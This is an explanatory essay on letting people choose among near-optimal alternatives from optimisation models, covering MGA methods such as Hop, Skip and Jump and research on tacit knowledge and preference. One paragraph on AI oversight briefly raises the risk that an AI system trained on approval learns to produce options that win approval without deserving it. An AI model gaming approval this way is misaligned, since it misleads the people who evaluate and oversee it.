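# Letting people choose among several good but different machine-generated solutions

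## Why the best solution by the stated objective may not be the best one for the person

Mathematical optimisation is a way of finding the best solution to a precisely stated problem. Planners use it to site power stations and sewage works, and airlines use it to schedule crews. Whoever states the problem supplies an objective, the quantity to minimise or maximise, and constraints, the conditions every acceptable solution must meet. A computer then searches the solutions that meet the constraints and returns the optimum, the one that does best on the objective.

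People can seldom write down everything they care about. One remedy, which engineers began to develop in the 1970s, is to have the computer return a few solutions that score nearly as well as the optimum but differ from one another, and let the person who must live with the result choose.

### The cheapest adequate diet

In 1945 the economist George Stigler asked how cheaply a person could eat and still be adequately nourished. He used the 1939 prices of 77 foods and minimum daily amounts for nine nutrients. The objective is to minimize daily cost, and the nine minimums are the constraints. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Willis and Petraglia, 1987) reports the exact optimum, a daily diet of wheat flour, cabbage, spinach, a sliver of beef liver and slightly more than a pound of dried navy beans, for 10.86 cents. Few people would eat this for long, but the solution doesn't account for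 taste or variety because neither is in the objective or the constraints.

The modelled score of a solution is how good it is by the objective the program was given, such as cost for a diet. Unmodelled value is whatever else makes the solution better or worse for the person, such as taste. A near-optimal solution is one whose modelled score is within a stated margin, called the slack, of the best possible score. Let X be the set of diets that meet the nutrient minimums, f(x) the cost of diet x, z* the lowest possible cost and s the slack. The near-optimal diets are all the x in X for which f(x) ≤ (1 + s)z*.

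Willis and Petraglia had a computer spend as little as possible on the foods in the cheapest diet while keeping the total cost within a given slack above the minimum. At 2% slack, which is a fifth of a cent a day, evaporated milk and lard replace the liver, and the amount of beans falls by more than a third. At 10%, the beans are gone and corn meal has been added. At 40%, none of the original foods are left. Whether 40% is too much is up to the person paying, but even 2%, which is very little, changes the diet.

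They also noticed that planners use models like this to draw up menus for schools, prisons and armies. If diners throw half the meal away, they no longer get the nutrients the constraints were there to guarantee, so the missing consideration can make a plan fail even the requirements that the model includes.

### Brill's argument

E. Downey Brill, a civil engineer at the University of Illinois, made the general case in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979). He was writing about public planning, where a scheme affects many people in ways that are hard to price. He complained that modellers worked under the "optimistic philosophy" of obtaining the answer. His argument, with some detail from his later work with colleagues, runs as follows.

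1. Planning models omit important considerations.
2. Many very different plans have almost the same modelled score.
3. So the plan people would prefer is often near-optimal without being optimal.

Hardly anyone disputes that a stated objective can leave out things that matter to the person. Liebman (1976), in *Some Simple-Minded Observations on the Role of Optimization in Public Systems Decision-Making*, described public problems as ill-defined, with fuzzy constraints and vague objectives. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, wrote that an issue may be left out because it is qualitative, because nobody knows of it yet, or because the decision makers have not revealed it. Hopkins, Brill and Wong (1981), in *Generating Alternative Solutions for Dynamic Programming Models of Water Resources Problems*, add that people's understanding of a problem changes as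 they look at possible solutions. If that is right, even a very patient interviewer could not uncover some omissions, because the person has no view on them until they see a plan.

The second step is an empirical claim, and the best early illustration is a wastewater problem. In *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981) considered a region with 15 sources of wastewater, 12 candidate sites for treatment plants and 15 possible routes for interceptors, the large sewers that carry flow between places. The cheapest plan costs $1.917 million a year and has six plants and nine interceptors. They then applied Brill's Hop, Skip and Jump method, which searches for a plan that uses as little as possible of what earlier plans used, and allowed the cost to rise by up to 10%. The resulting plan costs $2.076 million a year, about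 8% more, and has nine plants and seven interceptors. The two plans share only the four plants that the constraints require. They share no interceptors, although one new sewer follows an old route with the flow reversed.

A councillor looking at a map would see these as two different proposals. They put works in different neighbourhoods and dig up different roads, and the model includes none of these differences.

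Energy planners find the same thing on a much larger scale. Carnegie Mellon University describes two ways the United States could reach net-zero emissions at close to the lowest cost. One cuts emissions from electricity further and relies more on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The other uses more electricity and captures and stores more carbon.

Suppose a model has fifty near-optimal plans and omits a consideration that is unrelated to cost. The cheapest plan then has a one in fifty chance of also being the best on that consideration. It could still be the right choice overall if people care much more about the last few per cent of cost than about anything the model leaves out. That would be a surprising assumption to make about sewers, but modellers who report only the optimum make it without saying so.

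*An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each solution is a pair of numbers, (x₁, x₂), in a triangle with corners at (1, 100), (100, 1) and (99, 100). The objective is to make x₁ as large as possible, while x₂ stands for something the person values but the model omits. The optimum is (100, 1). If the person accepts an x₁ 1% below the maximum, they can choose (99, 100) and get a hundred times as much x₂. Viens and colleagues chose the triangle to make this point, so the example shows that such trade-offs are possible, but not how common they are.

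The optimum is also fragile. If the last corner moves from (99, 100) to (100, 100), a change well within the error of most cost estimates, every point on one edge of the triangle ties for the best score. The computer then picks arbitrarily from that edge and may return the best or the worst value of x₂. Real planning data are at least this uncertain. According to *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness of Mixed Integer DC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), near-optimal solutions can differ in score by considerably less than the uncertainty in the problem definition. In such cases, errors in the data can determine which solution ranks first, and a planner who insists on that solution gives up benefits the model leaves out for a saving that may not exist.

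The second step of Brill's argument does not always hold, because some problems do not have many different near-optimal solutions. Chang and colleagues warn that a search may find very few alternatives within the cost target, or many that hardly differ. Viens and colleagues note that the near-optimal set can even contain a single solution, most often in problems built from yes-or-no decisions. The person then has nothing to choose from and can only accept the plan, allow solutions further from the optimum, or change the problem.

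### Why adding objectives does not settle it

An obvious reply to Brill is to add the missing considerations to the model. Multi-objective optimisation does this by taking several objectives at once and looking for the Pareto-optimal solutions, where improving one modelled objective would make another worse. Brill's generation of engineers called these solutions "noninferior" and all others "inferior". The analyst keeps the noninferior solutions and discards the rest. This seems safe because every discarded plan has an alternative that is at least as good on every modelled objective and better on at least one.

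Choosing the best solution by the stated objectives is safe only if the list of objectives is complete. In a hypothetical example, a model compares three plans for a sewage works by their annual cost and the pollution that reaches the river, but omits the smell.

| Plan | Annual cost (modelled) | Pollution reaching the river (modelled) | Homes within smelling distance (omitted) |
|---|---|---|---|
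| A | $2.00 million | 30 tonnes | 400 |
| B | $2.20 million | 22 tonnes | 350 |
| C | $2.05 million | 31 tonnes | 10 |

Plan C costs more and pollutes more than plan A, so an analysis of only cost and pollution eliminates it. Plans A and B remain because A is cheaper and B is cleaner. Many towns would gladly pay an extra $50,000 a year and accept one more tonne of pollution to spare 390 homes the smell, but they will never get to choose plan C because nobody shows it to them.

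The inferior-region argument is that when a model omits a consideration that matters, the plan people would prefer may be among the solutions that a multi-objective analysis discards as inferior. *Exploring Technology Pathways to Achieve Deep Decarbonization in the United States* (DeCarolis, 2021) presents the simplest version, in which the model includes one objective and omits another, and the true optimum is suboptimal by the model's objective.

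Adding smell as a third objective would make plan C Pareto-optimal, but somebody has to think of smell first. The same problem would remain for any other missing objective. *Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems* (2021) observes that an objective may be missing because nobody knew of it or because of an unconscious bias. Allowing slack helps even when nobody has thought of the missing objective. If the search accepts any plan within 5% of plan A on both cost and pollution, it keeps plan C, and a resident looking at the map can then consider what the model left out.

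Chang and colleagues had further complaints about the multi-objective approach: some objectives are hard to measure, computing the full set of noninferior solutions becomes impractical with many more than two objectives, and many solutions in that set would have people build nearly the same thing.

Multi-objective methods are still useful. Viens and colleagues think they work well when the modeller knows the extra concern at the outset and can express it mathematically. Chang and colleagues offer near-optimal alternatives as a supplement to the noninferior set, and say that their approach does not apply to problems a model can define clearly. The case for showing people near-optimal solutions therefore depends on how much reason there is to suspect that the model omits something important. That suspicion is nearly always reasonable for a public works scheme, but it may not be for cutting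 steel sheets with the least waste.

### Three ways to bring the person in

If the model is incomplete and a person knows some of what is missing, that person has to take part somewhere in the process. This person, here called the evaluator, judges the solutions and chooses or corrects them.

The evaluator can specify more in advance. Colorni and Tsoukiàs, in *Designing alternatives in decision problems*, credit the decision analyst Ralph Keeney with the most systematic version of this approach. Keeney wanted decision makers to begin with what they value and derive the alternatives from that, whereas most work in the field starts with "given a set A of alternatives" and doesn't ask where the set came from. Colorni and Tsoukiàs share his concern that the best member of a bad set is still a bad choice. But in their own account, clients usually arrive with a vague idea, find that nothing built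 from it satisfies them, and only then add a new attribute or a new kind of option. This suggests that people can specify in advance the considerations they can already name, but have to add the others later.

Another possibility is to show the evaluator one solution and let them ask to change one part while keeping the rest. A resident might accept the whole sewage plan except for the plant beside the school. Optimisation software can handle such a request fairly easily. Chang and colleagues mention adding constraints that keep the attractive parts of a plan in place while the computer reworks the remainder. The evaluator only has to say what they object to in this plan, without explaining what makes a plan good. However, changing one part may alter others. In the wastewater example, shrinking a few plants and sewers brought new ones into the plan elsewhere, because the flow has to go somewhere.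 An evaluator who only sees variations on one plan may also never learn that a very different one costs about the same.

The evaluator can also choose from an option set, a small group of solutions shown together. Hopkins and colleagues argue that people have knowledge the model cannot contain, and that to apply it they need to see alternatives that visibly differ in the respects this knowledge concerns. People can use such knowledge even if they can't put it into words (philosophers call this tacit knowledge). Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024) build on this idea in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*. Their procedure asks people to pick their favourite energy systems from a set, without asking why. A program then works out which technical features distinguish the favourites and searches for more designs with those features. They tested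 the procedure on a model of Portugal with simulated preferences, so we don't yet know how well it would work with the choices of an actual mayor or farmer.

These methods are easy to combine. Someone can state a few requirements, choose among the plans that meet them, and then ask for a change to the plan they chose. If the choice reveals an overlooked objective that the modeller can measure, Chang and colleagues suggest adding it to the model and starting again.

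The same difficulty arises in overseeing AI systems, which means checking and correcting what they do. An AI agent told to make a piece of software run faster optimises for speed, and a chatbot trained on users' ratings optimises for ratings, but neither measure covers everything people want from the result. A more capable system gets closer to the optimum of its stated objective, which doesn't help with what the objective omits. Longer instructions help only to a point, because evaluators don't think of many of their objections until they see the result. Choosing among several good but different proposals is easier for them, and the open agency model, a proposal for organising AI systems, gives people this role. The analogy with the wastewater program calls for caution, because that program computed its plans without regard to who would choose among them, whereas training an AI system on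 people's approval may teach it to produce options that win approval without deserving it.

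## How tacit knowledge enters a choice

Showing people several options makes sense only if they bring something to the choice that the model lacks. Part of what they bring is tacit knowledge, an idea from Michael Polanyi, who started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell" in *The Tacit Dimension*.

People also have prejudices and habits that they cannot explain. An evaluator who prefers one plan but can't say why may be drawing on twenty years of experience, or may be influenced by the order in which they saw the plans.

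### What Polanyi meant

Polanyi often used the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist knows how to keep their balance but usually cannot say how, and may even have a wrong theory of it and still ride. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) explains that a cyclist corrects a lean by steering into a curve on the side of the lean, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the lean. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this rule. So even when someone can state what a skilled person knows, the statement may be useless to anyone who lacks the skill.

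In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. People are focally aware of what they attend to, and subsidiarily aware of what they rely on to attend to something else. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the face and relies on the eyes, the chin and many other features. Their knowledge is tacit to the extent that they cannot say what these features are.

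British police once had a file of 550 slides of facial features, from which a witness picked the closest eyes, lips and chin. The police treated the resulting portrait as only one clue among others. Even a photograph may not be enough to recognise someone. Polanyi recounts that Klaus Fuchs, who had passed on atomic secrets, hesitated over pictures of his suspected accomplice and recognised the man only in a film of him walking. If planning is similar, a map or a site visit may help evaluators use knowledge that a table of costs and capacities would not bring out.

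Polanyi eventually claimed that all knowledge is tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. Preston (2022) argues that his theory works better for some problems than for others, and that Polanyi was wrong to see a common pattern in all of them. The case for option sets requires only that some people have relevant knowledge they could not have written down for the modeller, so it doesn't depend on who is right.

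### Skills, unmentioned facts and new preferences

Only some of what a modeller isn't told is tacit in Polanyi's sense. Suppose three people reject the same plan for a sewage works. A plant operator senses that the layout will cause trouble but can't say why. A resident knows that the access lane floods every spring and could have said so, but nobody asked and it didn't come to mind until the plan showed lorries using the lane. A councillor had no view on whether one large works is better than several small ones until seeing both maps.

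The modeller should respond differently to each of them. The modeller can add the flooding lane to the model as a constraint, and the computer will then avoid it without the resident's help. The operator has to look at each new plan, unless somebody can work out what the operator is reacting to. The councillor only has to see some plans first. Similarly, in school planning, people discovered some of their own constraints only when they saw maps.

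Psychologists have studied the councillor's situation at length. Simon et al. (2008) note that people are often unsure what they prefer, hold inconsistent preferences and change them while deciding. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews two decades of experiments and concludes that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. He borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third.

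Some of that evidence concerns two road safety programmes. Programme X saves more lives than programme Y, but at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% took X. Other people saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing, and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers imply a preference, since someone who says X would have to cost less than its actual $55 million to match Y should prefer Y. By this method, only 4% preferred X.

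Both groups faced the same trade-off between lives and money. According to the explanation Slovic reports, people who choose look for a reason, and the most important consideration gives them one, while people who fill in a number have to calculate. Choosing from a set therefore probably gives extra weight to whatever seems most important to the evaluator, so the choice doesn't simply reveal what they wanted all along.

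People do have some settled preferences. Slovic's conclusion that people construct their preferences applies to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Someone who has always hated liver already has that preference before seeing a menu. Economists also eventually eliminated inconsistencies in people's preferences in experimental markets, using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A town that builds a sewage works once in a generation gets none of these. Slovic also cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argued that doctors who lay out treatments for a patient help to construct the patient's preference, and should do so consciously and without dominating. Whoever assembles an option set also helps to construct the chooser's preference, and should take the same care.

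### What comparison brings out

Much of the operator's skill is probably recognition. According to the psychologist Herbert Simon, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, which supplies the answer. He and his colleague William Chase estimated that chess masters can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

People can often recognise an answer they could not have found. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein give the example of a creativity test that asks for one word that goes with dive, light and rocket. Few people find the answer quickly, but everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. They add that Garry Kasparov saw patterns in chess that other grandmasters could not see unaided, but that those players recognised he was right when someone led them through the patterns. This is a good reason to have a computer search for plans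 and a person judge them, at least where a good plan is as easy to recognise as the right word in that test.

However, tacit knowledge can work without comparison. When Klein and his colleagues studied commanders of firefighting crews in the 1980s, they found that a commander usually thought of one option, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if he saw a problem. He moved on to another only if he couldn't easily fix the first. Klein's team had expected commanders to weigh up two options. Commanders have very little time and more than a decade of fires to draw on, so the study doesn't tell us much about a resident with a month to study sewer options. But it does mean that anyone who recommends an option set has to explain what seeing the options together adds.

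*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) describes an experiment in which 112 students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 10 KY programs and had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5. The other had written 70 but had an average of 3.0. Some students saw both candidates, and others saw only one. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the average salaries they offered. Students who saw both candidates offered $33,200 to the one with more experience and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Students who saw only one offered $26,800 if it was the more experienced candidate and $32,700 if it was the one with better grades. The candidate who received the higher offer therefore changed depending on whether students saw both. The statistical evidence for this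 reversal is stronger than for the $2,000 gap between the candidates seen together, which is weak by itself.

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. The students knew what a good grade average was, but they couldn't tell whether 70 KY programs was a lot until they saw a candidate with 10. In a second experiment, 202 students priced two CD players, one with less distortion and the other with room for more discs. Hsee told half of them the range of distortion for most players on the market.

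| What the students saw | 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | 20 discs, 0.01% distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Both players, no range | $228 | $204 |
| One player, no range | $212 | $256 |
| Both players, with the range | $222 | $186 |
| One player, with the range | $222 | $177 |

The reversal disappeared once students knew the range. For measured attributes, printing the best and worst values beside each figure may therefore do the same job as an option set with less effort. But a planner can print a range only for something they have thought to measure.

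Here the argument for option sets goes beyond Hsee's evidence. His questionnaires listed the attributes, but an evaluator looking at plans has to notice features that nobody listed. A resident who sees a plan with nine treatment plants may not think about lorry traffic until they see another with six. This seems a likely and natural extension of his experiments, but Hsee did not test it.

Comparing options side by side does not always improve the judgement, because it makes differences visible whether or not they matter to the person who has to live with the result. It did help in Hsee (1998). People who saw one dinnerware set at a time valued 24 intact pieces above a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one, and they were surely right, since its owner can throw the broken pieces away. The benefit is less clear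 for the CD players. Most listeners would probably not hear the difference between 0.003% and 0.01% distortion, and the buyer will take only one player home.

### Choosing without knowing why

Evaluators may not know why they picked a plan, so the reasons they give should be treated with caution before being put into the model. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, summarised in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, passers-by judged the quality of articles of clothing laid out in a row. They chose the right-most article far more often than chance would predict, although the researchers had randomised the order. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everybody denied its influence when the researchers asked about it.

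Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Even under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the hint. Maier gave some people a useless hint before the useful one, and all of them credited the useless one.

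The passers-by were responding to something irrelevant and Maier's subjects had solved the problem, but neither group could give the true cause of what they did. An evaluator's failure to explain a choice is therefore equally weak evidence of tacit knowledge and of bias.

Researchers still dispute how far this generalises. Early critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of one related study found clear evidence that people could report them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the clothing study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to be about. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) called Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but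 noted that no empirical research programme was continuing its work.

Asking for reasons might also make the choice itself worse. Polanyi would have expected this, since he thought pianists can paralyse themselves by concentrating on their fingers. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste strawberry jams and compared their preferences with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups made choices further from expert opinion than the control group's. Wilson and Schooler suggest that giving reasons draws attention to poor criteria, and that rating many attributes makes the options seem more alike.

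This evidence deserves only moderate weight. The jam study was small, and agreement with experts is a doubtful standard for taste, because a student who enjoys a jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake. The standard is more reasonable for courses, where experts may know things that a student doesn't. In a follow-up, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that thinking about reasons might lead people to better informed and less impulsive preferences, but they maintain that it can have drawbacks. The follow-up comes from the same research group, so it is not an independent replication.

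Asking people about specific cases can make some tacit knowledge explicit, though it takes work. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers took them through specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. They confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme. For an option set, this suggests letting evaluators choose first and then asking what they noticed in particular plans. If they are only asked to justify their choice, the reasons they give may not be the real ones.

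### When such judgement deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement is flawed, and Klein had spent much of his admiring it. They expected to disagree, and found that they mostly did not. They concluded that skilled intuition develops only under two conditions:

1. The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning that there are stable relationships between things a person can observe and what happens later.
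2. The person has had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through prolonged practice and feedback that is rapid and unequivocal.

The nurses met both conditions. Stock pickers don't meet the first, because stock prices already reflect any public information that would predict them. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and grain inspectors, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and college admissions officers. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, because they were expert at some of their tasks and not at others.

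Kahneman and Klein consider it normal for experts to have reliable intuitions about some parts of their work and not others, and this applies to planning as well. An operator who has run treatment plants for twenty years has had plenty of feedback on which layouts clog, but that experience gives them no special ability to predict the town's population in thirty years. The operator may feel equally sure about both. Kahneman and Klein do not think confidence reliably shows whether an intuition is valid, since it often reflects how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is.

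Feedback can also mislead. In one story, an early twentieth-century physician often had a feeling that certain patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which infected them and made his intuitions come true.

On average, formal methods do well against human judges. Kahneman and Klein report an analysis of 136 studies that compared clinical judgement with mechanical prediction, mostly in psychology and medicine. The mechanical methods were better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65. This counts against trusting experts in general, but the tasks were mostly noisy or highly complex, and algorithms have an advantage there because they use weak cues consistently. Kahneman and Klein also accept that an algorithm is appropriate only where there is confidence in the list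 of variables, a condition that an incomplete planning model does not meet.

### A statistical test for knowledge the algorithm lacks

A physician who makes more mistakes than an algorithm may still notice things that are not in its data, so comparing their average accuracy doesn't show whether the physician knows something extra. Rohan Alur and colleagues devised a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), which checks whether human judgements still predict the outcome among cases that the algorithm cannot distinguish.

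Let X be the information available to the algorithm, A the person's judgement and Y the outcome. The hypothesis is that A and Y are independent given X, meaning that once we know X, knowing the judgement doesn't help predict the outcome. If the data contradict this, the judgement contains information about the outcome that no algorithm could extract from X alone.

Suppose a physician sees ten pairs of patients, and the two patients in each pair have identical records. In each pair, the physician admits one patient and sends the other home, and exactly one of the two turns out to need hospital care. Using only the records, the physician would have a 50% chance of being right about each pair, and about a 1% chance (11 in 1,024) of being right about at least nine of the ten. A physician who does that well has probably noticed something that isn't in the records, such as how the patients looked.

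Alur and colleagues applied their test to emergency physicians treating acute gastrointestinal bleeding, for which hospitals have a common risk score. The results suggested that the physicians were using valuable information that the score lacked. Alur and colleagues argued that this supports having experts work with an algorithm even where it handily outperforms them. They added that passing information from expert to algorithm is a separate problem, which depends on the design of the procedure.

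In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) present a procedure that uses human judgement to separate cases the algorithm can't distinguish, and they prove that this improves on any feasible algorithmic predictor. In their data, algorithms often beat people on average, but human judgement could still improve predictions for particular cases that could be identified in advance. A hospital could therefore ask for a physician's opinion where it is likely to help and follow the algorithm elsewhere.

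The meaning of a positive result depends on the algorithms in the comparison. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) points out that an expert who improves on a limited class of models may have information missing from the data, a better rule for using the same data, or both. Knowing that a lane floods would be an example of missing information. The operator's sense of a bad layout might be a better rule, applied to a drawing that the computer also has.

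The test detects information, which does not always come from expertise. The physician with the unwashed hands would pass, since the patients he picked out did go on to get typhoid. A similar difficulty arises whenever a judgement leads to action. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers who decide which students to help. It treats a link between the advisers' actions and later outcomes as necessary for well-targeted help, but not as proof of it. If the help worked equally well for everyone, advisers who gave it at random would also produce such a link.

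Prejudice can also pass the test. A loan officer might dislike applicants from one street, at a bank that doesn't record addresses. If people on that street default more often, the officer's dislike predicts defaults and so adds information. Whether the bank should use that information is an ethical question. A fixed habit of refusing everyone below a certain income would not pass, because the algorithm already has the income. Neither would an arbitrary preference, such as one for whichever file is on top of the pile.

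The test also needs many similar cases with recorded outcomes, but a town choosing a sewage works has only one case and will wait years for the outcome. The planners can still shuffle the order of the plans and see whether the evaluator keeps choosing the same plan or the same position. They could also show the operator forty existing works that the model rates equally good, ask which ones have given trouble, and compare the answers with the maintenance records.

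## How programs generate solutions that are good and different

An operator can only sense trouble in a layout they are shown. Listing the ten plans with the best modelled scores usually gives them little variety, because the tenth plan tends to be the best plan with one pipe moved. To return plans that differ more, a program has to search for difference directly while keeping the score from falling too far.

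### Hop, Skip and Jump

The classic method, Hop, Skip and Jump, turns the objective into a constraint and needs only ordinary optimisation software. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, by Brill, Chang and Hopkins, illustrates it with a regional commission's land use problem.

1. Find the optimum and note its score, z*.
2. From then on, accept only near-optimal solutions, which cost at most (1 + s)z*.
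3. List every variable that is above zero in any solution found so far. Among the acceptable solutions, find the one with the smallest sum of the listed variables.
4. Repeat step 3 with the longer list, until the search returns an old solution or every variable is on the list.

A variable here is a quantity the program can set, such as the capacity of one treatment plant. If K is the list, step 3 minimises the sum of x_k over all k in K.

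Suppose a town needs 100 units of water and can buy from three sources at unit costs of 10, 10.5 and 11. The cheapest plan costs 1,000, so with 5% slack a plan can cost up to 1,050.

| What the program minimises | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Use of source 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,050 |
| Use of sources 1 and 2 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1,050 |

In the last search, each unit moved from source 1 to source 3 adds 1 to the cost. The slack lets the cost rise by another 50, so the program can move 50 units. All three sources are then on the list. Their total is always 100, so the program can't reduce it and the method stops.

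With 10% slack the town can spend 1,100, exactly the cost of buying everything from source 3. So when the program minimises the use of source 1, every blend of sources 2 and 3 now does equally well. If the program returns a blend, all the sources are on the list, and the method stops without showing the town either source alone. Chang and colleagues suggest adding cost, with a very small weight, to the sum that the program minimises. They wanted to keep useless facilities out of the plans, but the added cost also breaks this tie in favour of source 2, and the next search then returns source 3 alone.

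The choice of variables for the list also matters. In their wastewater problem, Chang and colleagues normally listed the capacities of plants and sewers. When they instead listed the yes-or-no decisions about what to build, the last plan was again almost the same as the optimum. The only difference was that it treated the wastewater from one source on site.

### How much slack to allow

Chang and colleagues called their 10% slack arbitrary and also tried other values. At 5%, the method found four plans instead of three, but they were more alike. The first alternative differed from the optimum in 16 locations, compared with 23 of a possible 24 at 10% slack. Doubling the slack from 10% to 20% added almost nothing in this problem. The first alternative was the same as at 10%, and the next one cost only about 11% more than the optimum.

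Slack affects other problems very differently. Ahanor, Medal and Trapp (2022), in *DIVERSITREE*, counted 181 near-optimal solutions to a railway timetabling problem at 1% slack and 6,264 at 3%. Crozier (2025), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness*, looked for different ways to run the generators on a power grid. The search found five when solutions could cost up to $100 more than the cheapest, and 50 when they could cost up to $10,000 more. Crozier used no slack for the separate problem of choosing which of the grid's lines to switch off, because so many arrangements tie for the lowest cost.

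Energy planners often choose a round percentage for how far a design's cost may exceed the minimum. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) uses 10% in a study of importing fuels made with electricity. It applies the 10% to each import route separately, so a near-optimal design for an expensive route may cost far more than the cheapest design overall. Evaluators who are shown such designs should therefore see the total cost next to each.

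With a hard limit, Hop, Skip and Jump also gives no weight to saving money, so it will use all the slack for even a small increase in difference. In the water example, both alternatives cost exactly 1,050. Chang and colleagues tried a gradual limit instead. Satisfaction with the cost fell steadily from 1 at the optimum to 0 at 10% above it. Satisfaction with the difference was 1 for a plan that used nothing from earlier plans, and fell towards 0 as a plan reused more. The program then maximised the smaller of the two. It found five plans, including the optimum, and the most expensive cost 7.5% more than the minimum. This seems a sensible compromise, although the modeller now has to guess two satisfaction scales instead of one percentage.

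### Searching in random directions

Hop, Skip and Jump can't produce more plans once it runs out of variables. Chang and colleagues therefore also tried a random method, in which the program picks some variables at random and maximizes their sum within the slack. Modern versions usually give every variable a random weight between −1 and 1. The searches are independent, so many computers can run them at once, and the analyst can stop whenever there are enough plans.

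The comparison also included a third method, which used a standard program to collect 32 plans within the cost limit and then kept the ten that differed most. All three methods had 10% slack.

| Method | Plans | Average annual cost | Average computer time per plan | How the plans mostly differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hop, Skip and Jump | 3 | $2.034 million | 2.72 seconds | A few large plants or many small ones |
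| Random directions | 10 | $1.980 million | 2.36 seconds | Similar numbers of plants and sewers in different places |
| Collect and screen | 10 | Lowest of the three | 1.83 seconds | One part stays the same while the rest changes |

Hop, Skip and Jump produced the largest differences, but only for its first two alternatives. The random method's plans were nearly as different, and it continued to produce them, while the screened plans were much more alike. When Chang and colleagues restarted Hop, Skip and Jump from three different plans, they also got ten plans, which were about as different as the random ones. The differences in computer time hardly matter on a problem this small.

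The last column of the table seems the most important. A resident who cares about having a plant nearby would learn a lot from the random plans. A councillor wondering whether the town should have one big works or several small ones would learn more from Hop, Skip and Jump. Nobody specified these kinds of variety, which came from the way each method searches.

Grid operators use a simplified model to choose which power lines to switch off. The model ignores voltage limits and energy losses because the full physics takes too long to compute. Crozier studied 13 scenarios, across two realistic networks, in which the model's best answer was physically impossible. For each scenario, the program looked for up to 30 alternatives and then checked them against the full physics.

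Hop, Skip and Jump found 22 to 24 workable arrangements per scenario on the smaller network, but at most one on the larger network. Random directions found 20 or 21 on the smaller network and at most three on the larger. Hop, Skip and Jump minimises the lines already in use, so it keeps disconnecting them, but the larger network needed more lines. A variant that rewards neither more lines nor fewer found 5 to 18 workable arrangements on the larger network, but at most five on the smaller.

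The test involved no human choice, but unlike most studies of alternatives, it let Crozier check every solution against the omitted consideration, which was physics. In all 13 scenarios, at least one method recovered something the model had left out. Which method did so depended on the direction of the model's error, and a planner who knew the direction in advance could correct the model instead. It is therefore safer to run several methods and pool their results, unless computing time is very short.

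Random searches can also return plans with unnecessary parts. A program that maximises the summed capacity of a few random sewers may build sewers nobody needs because the budget has room for them. Chang and colleagues found that minimising such a sum avoids this. *Dominance-Aware Generation of Near-Optimal Alternatives in Energy System Models* (van de Laar, 2025) goes further by treating each investment as a separate objective and favouring alternatives that no other alternative beats on every objective. By this standard, the older methods tend to produce fewer useful alternatives than van de Laar's.

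Such a filter is convenient, but it brings back the problem with Pareto-optimal solutions. In a model that counts only investment, spare lines in a grid are waste. Crozier notes that operators typically prefer spare paths through the network, so the filter may remove the solutions they would have chosen.

### Knowing when the search has missed something

Neither Hop, Skip and Jump nor a random search shows how much of the near-optimal set it has missed. Large energy models often have well over 100,000 variables and can take hours to solve once, so analysts tend to stop after a small number of searches. *ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025) compared several of these methods on a model of the Swiss energy system and found that they miss large areas of the set. Analysts could then tell a minister that the country needs a technology when a plan without it would cost about the same.

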